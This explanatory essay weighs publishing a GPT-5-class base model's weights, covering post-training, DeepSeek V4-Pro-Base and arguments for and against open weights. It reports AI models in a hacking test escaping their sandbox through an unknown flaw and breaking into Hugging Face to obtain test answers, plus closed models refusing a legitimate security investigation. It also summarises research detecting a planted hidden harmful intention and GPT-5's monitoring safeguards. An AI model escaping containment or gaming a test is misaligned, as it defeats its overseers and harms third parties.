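# Publishing the weights of a GPT-5-class base model: the arguments and the evidence

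## What a base model is and what publishing its weights does

A base model is a large language model that has completed the first stage of training but that its developer has not yet turned into an assistant such as ChatGPT. Its weights are the billions or trillions of numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and change it. Some developers put the weights online for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Others keep the weights on their own servers and offer the model only through a website, app or programming interface, which makes it "closed". Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether developers should publish the weights of the most capable base models. The debate often centres on "GPT-5-class" models, meaning those about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

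### From predicting text to answering questions

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Formally, training lowers the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next tokens. Predicting the next line of a chemistry textbook or a computer program is hard without some grasp of chemistry or programming, so the weights come to encode a good deal of knowledge. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4*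 (2026).

A base model, the product of pretraining, continues documents and does not reliably answer people. Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike explained why in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022): GPT-3, the company's large model at the time, had learned to predict internet text, which is a different skill from carrying out a user's task. Given the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences", GPT-3 returned more prompts of the same kind, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a sensible guess about a web page, since such a line could well come from a list of exercises. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with further training, began an explanation about people going to the moon.

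People who work with base models write prompts that look like the opening of the document they want, often with several solved examples at the top. In its 2023 announcement of GPT-4, OpenAI said the base model needed this kind of prompting to respond to exam questions with answers.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. To make InstructGPT, OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further on a smaller set of data) on examples of good answers written by people. People then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a separate model to predict those rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, to shift GPT-3's weights towards outputs that the separate model scored highly. The people doing the ranking preferred outputs from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.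 The whole procedure took less than 2% of the computing power and data used in pretraining, and OpenAI thought it mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had.

Developers now also use post-training to teach a model to reason at length before it answers and to operate tools such as a web browser or a code editor. For V4, DeepSeek trained specialist models for domains such as mathematics, coding and tool use, then trained a single model to imitate them all.

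Refusals also come from post-training. For GPT-4, OpenAI added a reward for declining certain requests and reported that the model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to disallowed requests. A base model has not been trained to avoid harmful continuations, though it also hasn't been trained to be a convenient helper.

### What a downloader can do

The developer of a closed model controls every user's access to it. In 2022 OpenAI listed some of the safeguards this allowed: reviewing an application before launch, filtering unsafe outputs, and monitoring for misuse. These checks work because each request passes through the company's servers. The company can also alter the model or close an account at any time.

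Someone who has the weights can use the model without going through its developer. They can run it on their own machines, where no outsider sees the prompts or answers. This privacy is useful to a hospital with patient records, and equally useful to a fraudster. They can also fine-tune the model on any data they choose. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, but they keep the resulting weights and can refuse a job. Having the weights also lets people study the network's internal workings while it runs, which is very important to researchers, and give copies to others.

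Hardware limits who can run a model of this size. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, gave the size of the August 2026 version of the finished V4-Pro as 893 gigabytes. DeepSeek's instructions for that version, reproduced in FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, include a command for running it on a single server with four of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The base model is larger, at roughly 1.6 terabytes, because DeepSeek stores most of its 1.6 trillion weights at eight bits each, while the finished model mostly uses four. A university department or a company can buy a machine that runs the base model, but most individuals would have to rent one.

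A developer cannot undo publication, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep and share copies. It can delete its download page, but it cannot remove those copies or fix them if it later discovers a problem. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models whose weights the company published, acknowledges that after release OpenAI could not add further protections or revoke access, even if attackers fine-tuned the models to bypass their refusals. How well refusals withstand such fine-tuning is a separate question, and it hardly applies to a base model, which has no trained refusals to remove.

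A developer can publish a model's weights without publishing everything used to train it. DeepSeek calls V4 "open-sourced", but the download does not include the training text or the reinforcement-learning tasks, so a downloader gets the result of pretraining without the means to repeat it.

### Which abilities are already in the base

Unusually, DeepSeek published scores for both the base and finished versions of V4-Pro, which shows what post-training adds. The table below gives results on four tests from the model card that DeepSeek released with the weights. MMLU-Pro consists of hard multiple-choice questions across academic subjects. SimpleQA-Verified tests knowledge of short, obscure facts. HMMT is a mathematics competition, and the scores are for its February 2026 round. SWE Verified tests whether the model can fix real software bugs. "Maximum thinking" means that the model may write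 a very long chain of reasoning before it answers.

| Test (% correct) | V4-Pro-Base | V4-Pro, no thinking | V4-Pro, maximum thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 73.5 | 82.9 | 87.5 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 55.2 | 45.0 | 57.9 |
| HMMT, February 2026 | not reported | 31.7 | 95.2 |
| SWE Verified | not reported | 73.6 | 80.6 |

The columns are not strictly comparable, so a gap of two or three points between the base and the finished model means very little. DeepSeek gave the base model five solved examples before each MMLU-Pro question and 25 before each SimpleQA question, and counted only exact matches with the reference answer. It tested the finished model as an assistant, with a different scoring rule for SimpleQA.

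Even so, the results suggest that post-training added few facts, if any. On obscure facts, the base model does almost as well as the finished model does when it reasons at length, and scores ten points higher than the finished model does when it answers without reasoning. Some of that ten-point gap may come from the finished model declining to guess, which a base model that has just seen 25 answered questions will seldom do.

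Comparing V4-Pro with V4-Flash, the smaller model in the family, also suggests that a bigger base adds knowledge but hardly any skill at contest mathematics. V4-Flash has less than a fifth as many weights as V4-Pro. On SimpleQA-Verified, its base model scores 30.1 and V4-Pro's scores 55.2, a gap of 25 points. After post-training, at maximum thinking, the gap is still 24 points. On the mathematics competition, the finished models are practically level, at 94.8 and 95.2.

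Reasoning seems to come from post-training. The same finished weights score 31.7 on HMMT when they answer straight away and 95.2 when they think at length, and reinforcement learning teaches models to think productively at length. This is a change from 2023, when OpenAI wrote that GPT-4's abilities seemed to come mainly from pretraining and that post-training did nothing for its exam results. The base may still contribute to reasoning, however. Varun Singh, who leads pretraining at the AI company Arcee, pointed to research suggesting that reinforcement learning combines elementary skills the base already has. *The Base Model is Dead* (Singh, 2026) accordingly described the base as a stock of skills for later training to draw on. DeepSeek published no score for V4-Pro-Base on long tasks with tools, so its tables don't show how much of that ability the model had before post-training.

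Post-training can also improve after a base model is released. DeepSeek's August 2026 version of V4-Pro scored 62.7 on DeepSWE, a software-engineering test, up from 12.8 for the April version, according to the model card that FriendliAI hosts. The new version has the same structure as the April model, but DeepSeek does not specify in its card whether the pretrained weights are the same, and a retrained base could account for part of the gain. If post-training produced most of the gain, then a published base model's abilities grow after release as other people's methods improve, and the developer cannot control this.

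### What "GPT-5-class" can mean

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) described a finished product, a single system that answers some questions quickly and thinks longer about others. A base model can be called GPT-5-class only in the sense that a competent developer can turn it into a model about as good as GPT-5, because the base model itself has not learned to do the long thinking on which GPT-5's results depend.

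A GPT-5-class base model may be surprisingly modest. In *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), AJ Kourabi and Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, reported that OpenAI had used the GPT-4o base model for o1, o3 and the whole GPT-5 series. They credited 18 months of OpenAI's progress to post-training alone. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, more than a year before GPT-5.

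OpenAI does not disclose which base model each of its models is built on. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* explains that outsiders infer this from a model's knowledge cutoff and the price of using it. The SemiAnalysis statement is therefore a report from outside the company, though other evidence fits it. The headline of an April 2026 article in The Next Web, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*, implies that every model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 was built on an older base.

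Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that the reasoning methods which appeared around September 2024 let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. To illustrate with round numbers, $20 million of pretraining plus $2 million of post-training with the newer methods could match $200 million of pretraining plus $2 million of the older post-training. Epoch AI warns that the factor of ten is rough and varies from test to test.

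For anyone deciding which base models to publish, a model's test scores and the computing used to train it may be poor guides to how strong a model somebody can make from it. The value of the published weights also depends on how much work remains. According to Epoch AI, most developers until recently used about a hundred times as much computing for pretraining as for post-training, so a free base model saved nearly all of the computing. Pretraining's share is falling. Singh, citing an interview with the head of Xiaomi's AI laboratory, reported a roughly equal split at the laboratory. Post-training also needs tasks to train on, which cost money and labour. Kourabi and Patel put the price of a mock website on which a model can practise at about $20,000, and wrote that OpenAI had bought hundreds. A lone hobbyist with a published GPT-5-class base model would still be a long way from having a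 GPT-5, while a well-funded company or a state would be much closer.

Pretraining has come to resemble the later stages of training. Singh estimates that web text made up about 85% of GPT-3's pretraining data in 2020, but 15% of the data for the recent MAI-Thinking-1, which includes a larger share of code and science. The comparison is approximate because the two developers categorize their data differently. Some developers also pretrain on synthetic text, which is text written by another model. Arcee used models to rephrase existing documents on a very large scale, and Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining data included question-and-answer examples of a kind formerly used in post-training. DeepSeek added "agentic data", which relates to carrying out tasks with tools, late in V4's pretraining. A base model from 2026 is therefore probably easier to steer into answering questions than GPT-3 was, and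 it may have more of an assistant's abilities before any post-training. Base and finished models still differ, but less sharply than the moon-landing example suggests.

### From GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base

The first big argument about publishing a base model was over GPT-2, which now looks tiny. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 and, worried about misuse, released only the smallest version, with 124 million weights. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million weights in May and August, as it set out in a progress report that summer. Between releases, outside partners at Cornell University tested whether readers believed GPT-2's articles, and others at a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied its use by extremists.

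OpenAI released the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, that November. By then the partners had found that readers gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public, and that fine-tuning could make GPT-2 produce extremist propaganda. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. It had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model. The episode set a precedent for releasing models in steps, but it showed little about whether the steps had prevented any harm, since there was no strong evidence of harm from the smaller versions either.

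OpenAI then stopped publishing the weights of its main models. Outsiders could use GPT-3 through a paid interface, but OpenAI gave only selected people access to the GPT-4 base model. According to a user's question on Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI in Foundry Models* page, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, offered to let researchers test it. Meanwhile, Meta and several Chinese companies kept publishing base weights, though their models were generally some distance behind the best closed ones.

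In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, a pair of reasoning models that Interconnects' *gpt-oss* called the company's first open language model since GPT-2. Before the release, OpenAI ran safety tests on the larger model, including versions it had deliberately fine-tuned for harm. It published the finished models but kept their base private.

On 24 April 2026 DeepSeek released a preview of V4, advertising performance "rivaling the world's top closed-source models" (DeepSeek, 2026). The downloads included both the finished V4-Pro and V4-Pro-Base, the model as it stood after pretraining, with 1.6 trillion weights. The MIT licence covers the weights and lets anyone use, modify, redistribute or sell them as long as they keep the copyright notice.

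### How strong the finished V4 Pro is

Whether this counts as publishing a GPT-5-class base model depends on how capable the finished V4 Pro was. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, reported on 1 May that V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old, and trailed the most capable models at the time by about eight months.

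CAISI ran V4 Pro at maximum thinking on nine benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the results it borrowed a method from school testing, item response theory. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the observed successes and failures, with each field weighted equally. It then converted the abilities to a scale on which 200 more points mean about three times the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800, compared with 999 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 1260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The estimate of an eight-month lag came from a wider fit of the same kind, with 16 benchmarks and 35 models.

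DeepSeek rated its model higher in its own technical report, putting it three to six months behind the best closed models on reasoning. CAISI calculated that DeepSeek's published scores would place it level with models only two months old. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. On three mathematics contests, V4 Pro scored within three or four points of GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI had built and never published, V4 Pro solved 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%, and on the privately held portion of the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 it scored 46% to 79%. Models tend to do better on tests whose questions, or similar ones, were available during training, so the unpublished tests deserve extra weight. CAISI also fixed its list of tests before it saw any results.

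CAISI may have underestimated DeepSeek's V4 Pro. It capped how much text the model could process on the programming and security tasks, and it says it tends to get lower scores than other evaluators on SWE Verified, where it measured 74% and DeepSeek measured 80.6%. The model's true capability may lie between the two estimates. This makes little difference to the argument about publication, because even the lower estimate puts the finished V4 Pro at the level of GPT-5, and anyone can download the base model it was built from.

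So no single company or government can now decide whether a GPT-5-class base model becomes public. A developer that withholds its own base model of that level still keeps something private, because its training data and strengths will differ from DeepSeek's, but a rough equivalent is permanently available. The remaining choice is whether to publish stronger base models, such as the one underlying GPT-5.5. CAISI scored the finished GPT-5.5 model 460 points above V4 Pro, which on its scale means more than ten times the odds of solving a given task.

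## The case for publishing the weights

Most public arguments for releasing stronger models are about open weights in general, and a developer could answer many of them by publishing a post-trained model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Researchers have separate reasons for wanting the base model.

### Ownership and the concentration of power

The best-known statement of the general case is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to US policymakers dated 24 July. It started with 25 signatories, and Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* counted more than 270 by 3 August. Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI signed, but Anthropic did not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the letter on the company's website three days later. He took it to be a response to reports that some US officials were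 considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

The signatories' argument about power begins with companies' dependence on the providers of closed models, who set the price and the rules and can withdraw access. If only a few providers exist, the signatories wrote, each is a single point of failure, and together they control a critical technology. A company with the weights on its own machines keeps a working model whatever the provider decides.

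Governments can cut off closed models too. Forlini (2026) writes in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that the Trump administration used export controls in June 2026 to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that users could get around Fable's restrictions on hacking tasks. Such an order cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded. *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI*, in the Hindustan Times, argues that open weights protect countries that would otherwise depend on one foreign supplier.

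Some people argue for open weights on grounds of ownership. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post about the letter, called open weights the only way an AI can truly belong to its user, and suggested they might separate "free yeomen" from "corporate serfs" if AI becomes central to the economy. But the blogger is neutral on policy and doubts that open weights can last.

A base model gives its owner more control than a finished one. A finished model comes with its developer's decisions about what to refuse, how to talk and which opinions to favour. The developer of a base model has made fewer of these decisions, though its choice of training text still affects how the model behaves. The owner can make the rest if they can pay for post-training.

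Elizabeth Seger, an AI policy researcher at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article. But in an earlier paper, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) judged that openness had been good for most AI development and advised against it, at least at first, for some highly capable models. Seger said in an interview with the Carnegie Council that closed models leave control with a very few large companies, while published ones may hand it to malicious people.

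Seger also pointed out in that interview that most of the possible harm requires only the weights, while many of the benefits require the training code, the data and an account of how the developer made the model. This is a serious problem for the argument about power. Anyone can use and alter DeepSeek's V4-Pro-Base, but they can't learn from the weights alone how to build its successor.

Truthout made the related objection that companies can spread customisable models through the whole economy without changing who owns the strongest systems and the data centres. The history of software offers some support, and Tech Policy Press gave the example of Firefox, an open-source browser in a market that a few large companies still dominate. Andy Konwinski shares the worry that a handful of private companies will decide who may work at the frontier. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not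 a solution* (2026), he proposes a well-funded research commons able to compete with them, and explicitly rejects openness at all costs.

Publishing the weights protects users from losing a model they already have, but it does much less to spread the ability to make the next one, which is still limited to those who can afford pretraining.

### Competition, cost and control of data

Public weights lower prices because any company with servers can offer the model. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that cloud providers and specialist hosting firms compete to sell the same product, which pushes the price towards the cost of the computing. The developer of a closed model competes with other models but not with other sellers of the same model.

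The savings can be large. Revolut, a European online bank, said its coding costs fell by 90% after it moved 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding products to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*. This figure covers one company's spending and doesn't measure whether the engineers' work was as good. Wider use also suggests that open models save money. Raffi Krikorian, the technology chief of Mozilla, which signed the letter, cited his organisation's estimate that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but only about 4% of the money (Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*).

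That 4% also raises the question of who will pay for future open models. Some companies that favour openness earn their money elsewhere. Hindustan Times noted that Meta's open models undercut its rivals at no cost to its advertising business, and that Nvidia sells more chips in more places if there are many small builders. Commercial motives don't make the signatories wrong, but they make the supply of open models fragile, because a company can stop publishing when its interests change.

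Customers also want to adapt models to their own work. By August 2025 developers had shared over 38,000 modified versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). Many of these versions may be trivial or abandoned, but providers of closed models cannot offer customers the same freedom to modify them.

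Running a model locally also keeps data private, whereas customers of a closed provider have to trust its promise not to keep or read their prompts. Amodei accepted most of this part of the letter, agreeing that open weights expand access, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. Amodei also called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

These benefits mostly come from finished models. A bank that wants cheaper coding help has little use for a text predictor that it must first train to follow instructions. But a base model is a better starting point for a company with the skill and data to do its own post-training, because there are fewer behaviors from another developer's post-training to undo.

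### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

The signatories admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because a developer loses control of the weights and cannot easily trace modified versions. They argued against prohibition because attackers already use advanced AI, and defenders therefore need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks.

A break-in that same month gave them an example. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for public download, reported that a malicious dataset uploaded to its site had exploited two weaknesses in its data-processing software. An AI agent then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several of the company's internal systems over a weekend. The company's monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion.

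The security team had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, including real attack commands, to find out what the agent had done. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first sent this material to leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) later reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attack data nor the stolen credentials left the company.

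The attackers were OpenAI's own models. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that it had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model could hack, and had made them less likely to refuse. The models were supposed to have no internet access beyond a channel for installing software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in the software that ran this channel, reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

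The incident supports the letter on two points. Safeguards on closed models can block legitimate defenders when they most need the models, while an organisation with a capable open model can carry on without anyone's permission. Keeping weights private also doesn't by itself make a model safe, as the signatories warned, since OpenAI had not published the weights of the models that attacked Hugging Face.

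The episode is weaker evidence for publishing frontier models. OpenAI afterwards admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme for security work, which suggests that approved access to a closed model, arranged in advance, could have solved the refusal problem, although it would not have kept the credentials in-house. Nobody compared GLM-5.2 with an unrestricted closed model on the same logs. The investigators also used a finished model, so the episode gives no particular reason to publish a base model. A single investigation also can't show how often open models help attackers.

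People drew much broader lessons from it. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, whose business depends on open models, said open source was the fastest way to get defensive tools to everyone. The company's disclosure was more restrained: "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models."

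Amodei disputed the general claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. The main example was biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defending a population would take years even in the best case. Amodei cited Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines, as an illustration.

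The two sides are partly talking about different risks. The letter's discussion of attackers and defenders covers only cybersecurity, where a defender with a good model can find a flaw in a program before an attacker does, and one patch can protect everyone who installs it. Even there, many organisations install patches late. No equivalent patch exists for human bodies, so giving attackers and defenders the same model does not give them equal chances in biological attacks.

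Supporters of openness can reply that vaccines are not the only defence. AI Frontiers pointed out that others can reduce the danger, including synthetic biology companies, which can control who gets dangerous materials. These controls would help a lot if an attacker had to buy from those companies, but much less if Amodei is right that widely available materials would be enough. Neither Amodei nor the signatories offered measurements of how much current models help an attacker. Amodei wanted both open and closed models tested before release to settle the matter, and did not propose a ban on open weights.

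### What researchers can learn only from a base model

A base model and the assistant made from it share the same pretraining, so a researcher who has both can see what post-training changed. A researcher who has only the assistant can't reliably separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training.

Only the few people to whom OpenAI gave access could test the GPT-4 base model. Early testers thought it was much more knowledgeable than the GPT-3.5 base model and remarkably good at guessing things about a prompt's author from a few paragraphs. It could imitate many voices, but it was sensitive to flaws in the prompt and sometimes responded to incoherent text by complaining about gibberish and then stopping. Other people could not check these informal impressions, because one tester was still waiting for OpenAI's permission to share the model's outputs. Researchers have since been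 able to run experiments on published base models instead of relying on such impressions.

One use of published weights is to find out where a trait comes from. People usually blame post-training for sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user without new evidence, because raters may reward agreement. To test this, Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 741 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. These came from 30 lineages of open models, each lineage being the path from pretraining to one released model. They gave each checkpoint a short moral story and supplied its first verdict, either "wrong" or "acceptable". They then added either a user's disagreement or a neutral remark, and measured how much more often the model abandoned the verdict after the disagreement than after the remark.

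In most cases the tendency existed before post-training. In Olmo 3 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, disagreement raised the chance of abandoning the verdict by 0.24 at the end of the first stage of pretraining. The increase reached 0.59 after 2,000 steps of the next stage, in which the developers introduced text resembling instructions and answers. Post-training strengthened the tendency in some models and weakened it in others.

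Post-training determined which questions a model gave way on. A checkpoint from an earlier stage of Tülu-3 8B's post-training removed 85% of the remaining error in predicting which questions the finished model gave way on, while a different model made from the same base removed only 19%. An auditor who has tested one assistant therefore can't assume that another from the same base has the same weak spots. But Huang and Cai needed hundreds of intermediate checkpoints to find this out, and a single published base model would have supported only part of the study.

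Base models may also be better at predicting what people do. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. They scored each model by its average −log p on people's responses, the same measure that pretraining lowers, so a lower score means a better match. Base models beat their post-trained versions in almost every comparison across three model families. Post-training worsened the match only slightly on average, by 0.11 standard deviations for assistants and 0.14 for reasoning models, but in the Qwen family the gap grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5.

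The researchers suggested that post-training teaches models to give correct answers where people make characteristic mistakes. That matters to anyone using a model as a stand-in for patients, students or voters. Further training doesn't always have this effect, since a model they fine-tuned on human responses predicted people better, even on new tasks.

Finished models also give a narrower range of answers than base models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared the Olmo 3 base model with 12 post-trained versions on 15 tasks. Each model was scored on how much its 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, with 0 for no difference. The base model averaged 0.32, while the finished reasoning model scored 0.12 and the finished assistant 0.11. Turning off the reasoning model's written reasoning did not bring the variety back.

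Some of the variety lost in post-training was wrong answers, and losing those does no harm. On creative writing, an AI judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, although the finished models' stories were more alike. A novelist looking for unexpected ideas or a researcher studying the range of opinion in the training text might still prefer the base model. On prompts about contested values, the reasoning model lost 78% of the base model's variety in the first stage of post-training.

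Base models can help with safety work as well. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, told an Olmo assistant in a hidden instruction that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should act helpful and honest for now. The assistant answered 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do after receiving too much change. Amram removed any answer that was harmful or looked unusual, then used the base model to calculate how probable each remaining answer was after two different introductions. One introduction described an assistant that secretly wanted to harm the user, and the other a neutral assistant. For an answer x, the score was

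Λ(x) = log P(x | harmful introduction) − log P(x | neutral introduction).

A positive score means the harmful introduction made the answer more likely. Amram summed the scores of 30 answers and tested whether the total could distinguish the secretly harmful assistant from an ordinary one. The measure was the probability that a randomly chosen set of answers from the harmful assistant would score higher than a set from the ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The base model reached 0.94. GPT-4.1, when asked directly which assistant had written the answers, reached 0.48, and the Olmo assistant itself reached 0.36.

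The method is limited as an audit because the auditor must already suspect a particular intention, and Amram planted this one with an instruction instead of training it in. Still, the method detected an intention that seemed invisible in the answers, using only a base model and two short descriptions.

Researchers can also use base models to see which practical skills exist before post-training, a question DeepSeek's published scores left open. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) compared two base models with their post-trained versions on repairing software. The Qwen base often edited the code and ran tests, but had trouble recovering from errors and finishing the job. The MiMo base more often kept exploring the code without starting to edit it. The post-trained models worked more reliably, but the comparison is rough because the researchers gave them different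 software tools.

These findings may not show a need for a base model stronger than those already public. Amram's study and the one by Karouzos and colleagues used models with about 7 billion weights, while V4-Pro-Base, which is already public, has 1.6 trillion. Amram also found that a base model from a different family could detect the secret-harm signal nearly as well as Olmo's own base, so auditors may not always need the exact base behind a closed model.

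The trend Binz and colleagues found is the best answer to this. If the effects of post-training keep growing with each generation, results from old or small models will become a poor guide to new ones. Binz and colleagues also noted that base versions of the larger models in the latest Qwen generations were unavailable. A developer could let researchers study a private base model on its own servers, but it would then choose who got access and perhaps what they could publish, as happened with GPT-4.

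### Whether precaution should keep open models behind

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss two days before GPT-5. It had approved the release partly because gpt-oss was weaker than the best closed models. Around the same time, Meta delayed its largest open model, citing new safety concerns. AI Frontiers objected to what it saw as an emerging consensus that companies would publish models behind the frontier and keep their best ones closed.

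AI Frontiers considered estimates of the probability and size of catastrophic harm from open models too uncertain to justify a general restriction. It cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which found AI's effect on the balance between attackers and defenders unclear. It considered the harm from restriction much more certain, because every business, researcher and public agency would have to rent its most capable tools from a few firms, which it called "digital feudalism". It concluded that governments should allow powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce.

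AI Frontiers qualified this position by accepting that an open model is easier to misuse than an equally capable closed one, that people can sometimes remove its refusals very easily, and that its developer may be unable to withdraw it. It was also willing, if necessary, to require independent testing before release and a documented decision.

One weakness is that waiting for confident evidence works best when people can correct their mistakes, and a company can't take back a model it has published. A company that wrongly withholds a model can still publish it a year later. Some losses from the delay are permanent, such as research that nobody did during that year, but they are unlikely to be as large as those from a successful biological attack. The default in favour of publication therefore depends on the chance of such an attack being very small, and AI Frontiers considered the estimate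 of that chance too uncertain to rely on.

AI Frontiers' claim that even the best models offered bad actors "only negligible advantages" is out of date for hacking. Less than a year after it was published, OpenAI's models found an unknown software flaw and broke into another company without anyone directing them to. Those models were closed and had reduced refusals, and the incident did not concern biology.

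How much users of open models lose depends on how far those models trail closed ones. Astral Codex Ten put the gap at about six months, close to the eight months CAISI estimated for V4 Pro. A delay of that length is a disadvantage, but it is far from serfdom. A short gap could matter more if AI begins to speed up its own development. More than 1,300 people signed a separate letter, organised by employees of frontier AI companies, warning that the leading developers may be close to automating AI research. The AI Frontiers argument is strongest against a rule that would keep open models behind closed ones indefinitely, whatever the tests showed, and much weaker against a delay of a few months while a developer tests a particular model.

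## The case for withholding the weights

People who want developers to keep the most capable weights private mostly accept that open models bring real benefits. Their argument concerns models capable enough to be dangerous, and it runs as follows:

1. The model, or something a competent person could make from it, can help people cause severe harm, such as a biological attack.
2. Publishing the weights removes the developer's means of preventing that harm, including monitoring, filters and the power to cut off a user.
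3. Publication is permanent.
4. People may discover or add dangerous abilities after release, when the developer can no longer do anything about them.
5. A developer should therefore demand stronger evidence of safety before publishing a model than before offering it from its own servers.

Much of the case for withholding the weights is empirical. Researchers can test whether a model helps people cause severe harm, though only indirectly, because nobody can run a real attack as an experiment. They can also measure how well monitoring and filters work, and how much a model improves after release. Hardly anyone disputes that publication is permanent. But the conclusion also depends on how much benefit people are willing to give up to avoid a small chance of disaster, which no test can settle.

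A simple calculation shows why permanence raises the standard of proof. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, D the harm a dangerous model would do if nobody could intervene, and B the benefit of releasing it. On average, publishing does more good than harm if

pD < B.

A developer that hosts the model can notice trouble and stop some of the harm, so that only a fraction f of D occurs. Hosting does more good than harm if

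pfD < B.

The highest acceptable p is therefore B/D for publishing and B/(fD) for hosting. If hosting prevents nine-tenths of the harm, f is 0.1, and the acceptable probability of danger is one-tenth as high for a published model as for a hosted one. Publishing usually brings more benefit than hosting, which narrows the gap. If it brings twice as much, the factor falls from ten to five. D should also count only the harm that people could not already do with other models. If the safeguards on hosted models hardly worked, f would be close to 1 and the argument would be much weaker.

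### What GPT-5's safeguards depended on

The release of GPT-5 shows what a developer that hosts its own model can do when it is unsure how dangerous the model is. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company treated GPT-5's reasoning model as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a label for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do so and applied the label as a precaution.

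The label triggered a set of safeguards, and most of them could not exist for published weights:

| Safeguard on GPT-5's reasoning model | What would happen to it if the weights were public |
|---|---|
| Training to refuse help with biological weapons and to avoid detailed help on research that could serve either medicine or weapons | It would last until someone trained it out; a base model never had it |
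| Two automated monitors on all traffic: one picks out biology, the other decides whether the user may see the answer | Downloaders would have no reason to run them |
| Scanning conversations, banning accounts and, in extreme cases, telling the police | OpenAI would see no conversations and have no accounts to ban |
| Identity checks on businesses that build on the model, and the power to suspend them | They would not need OpenAI's permission |
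| A less restricted version for vetted life scientists | Anyone could make a less restricted version |
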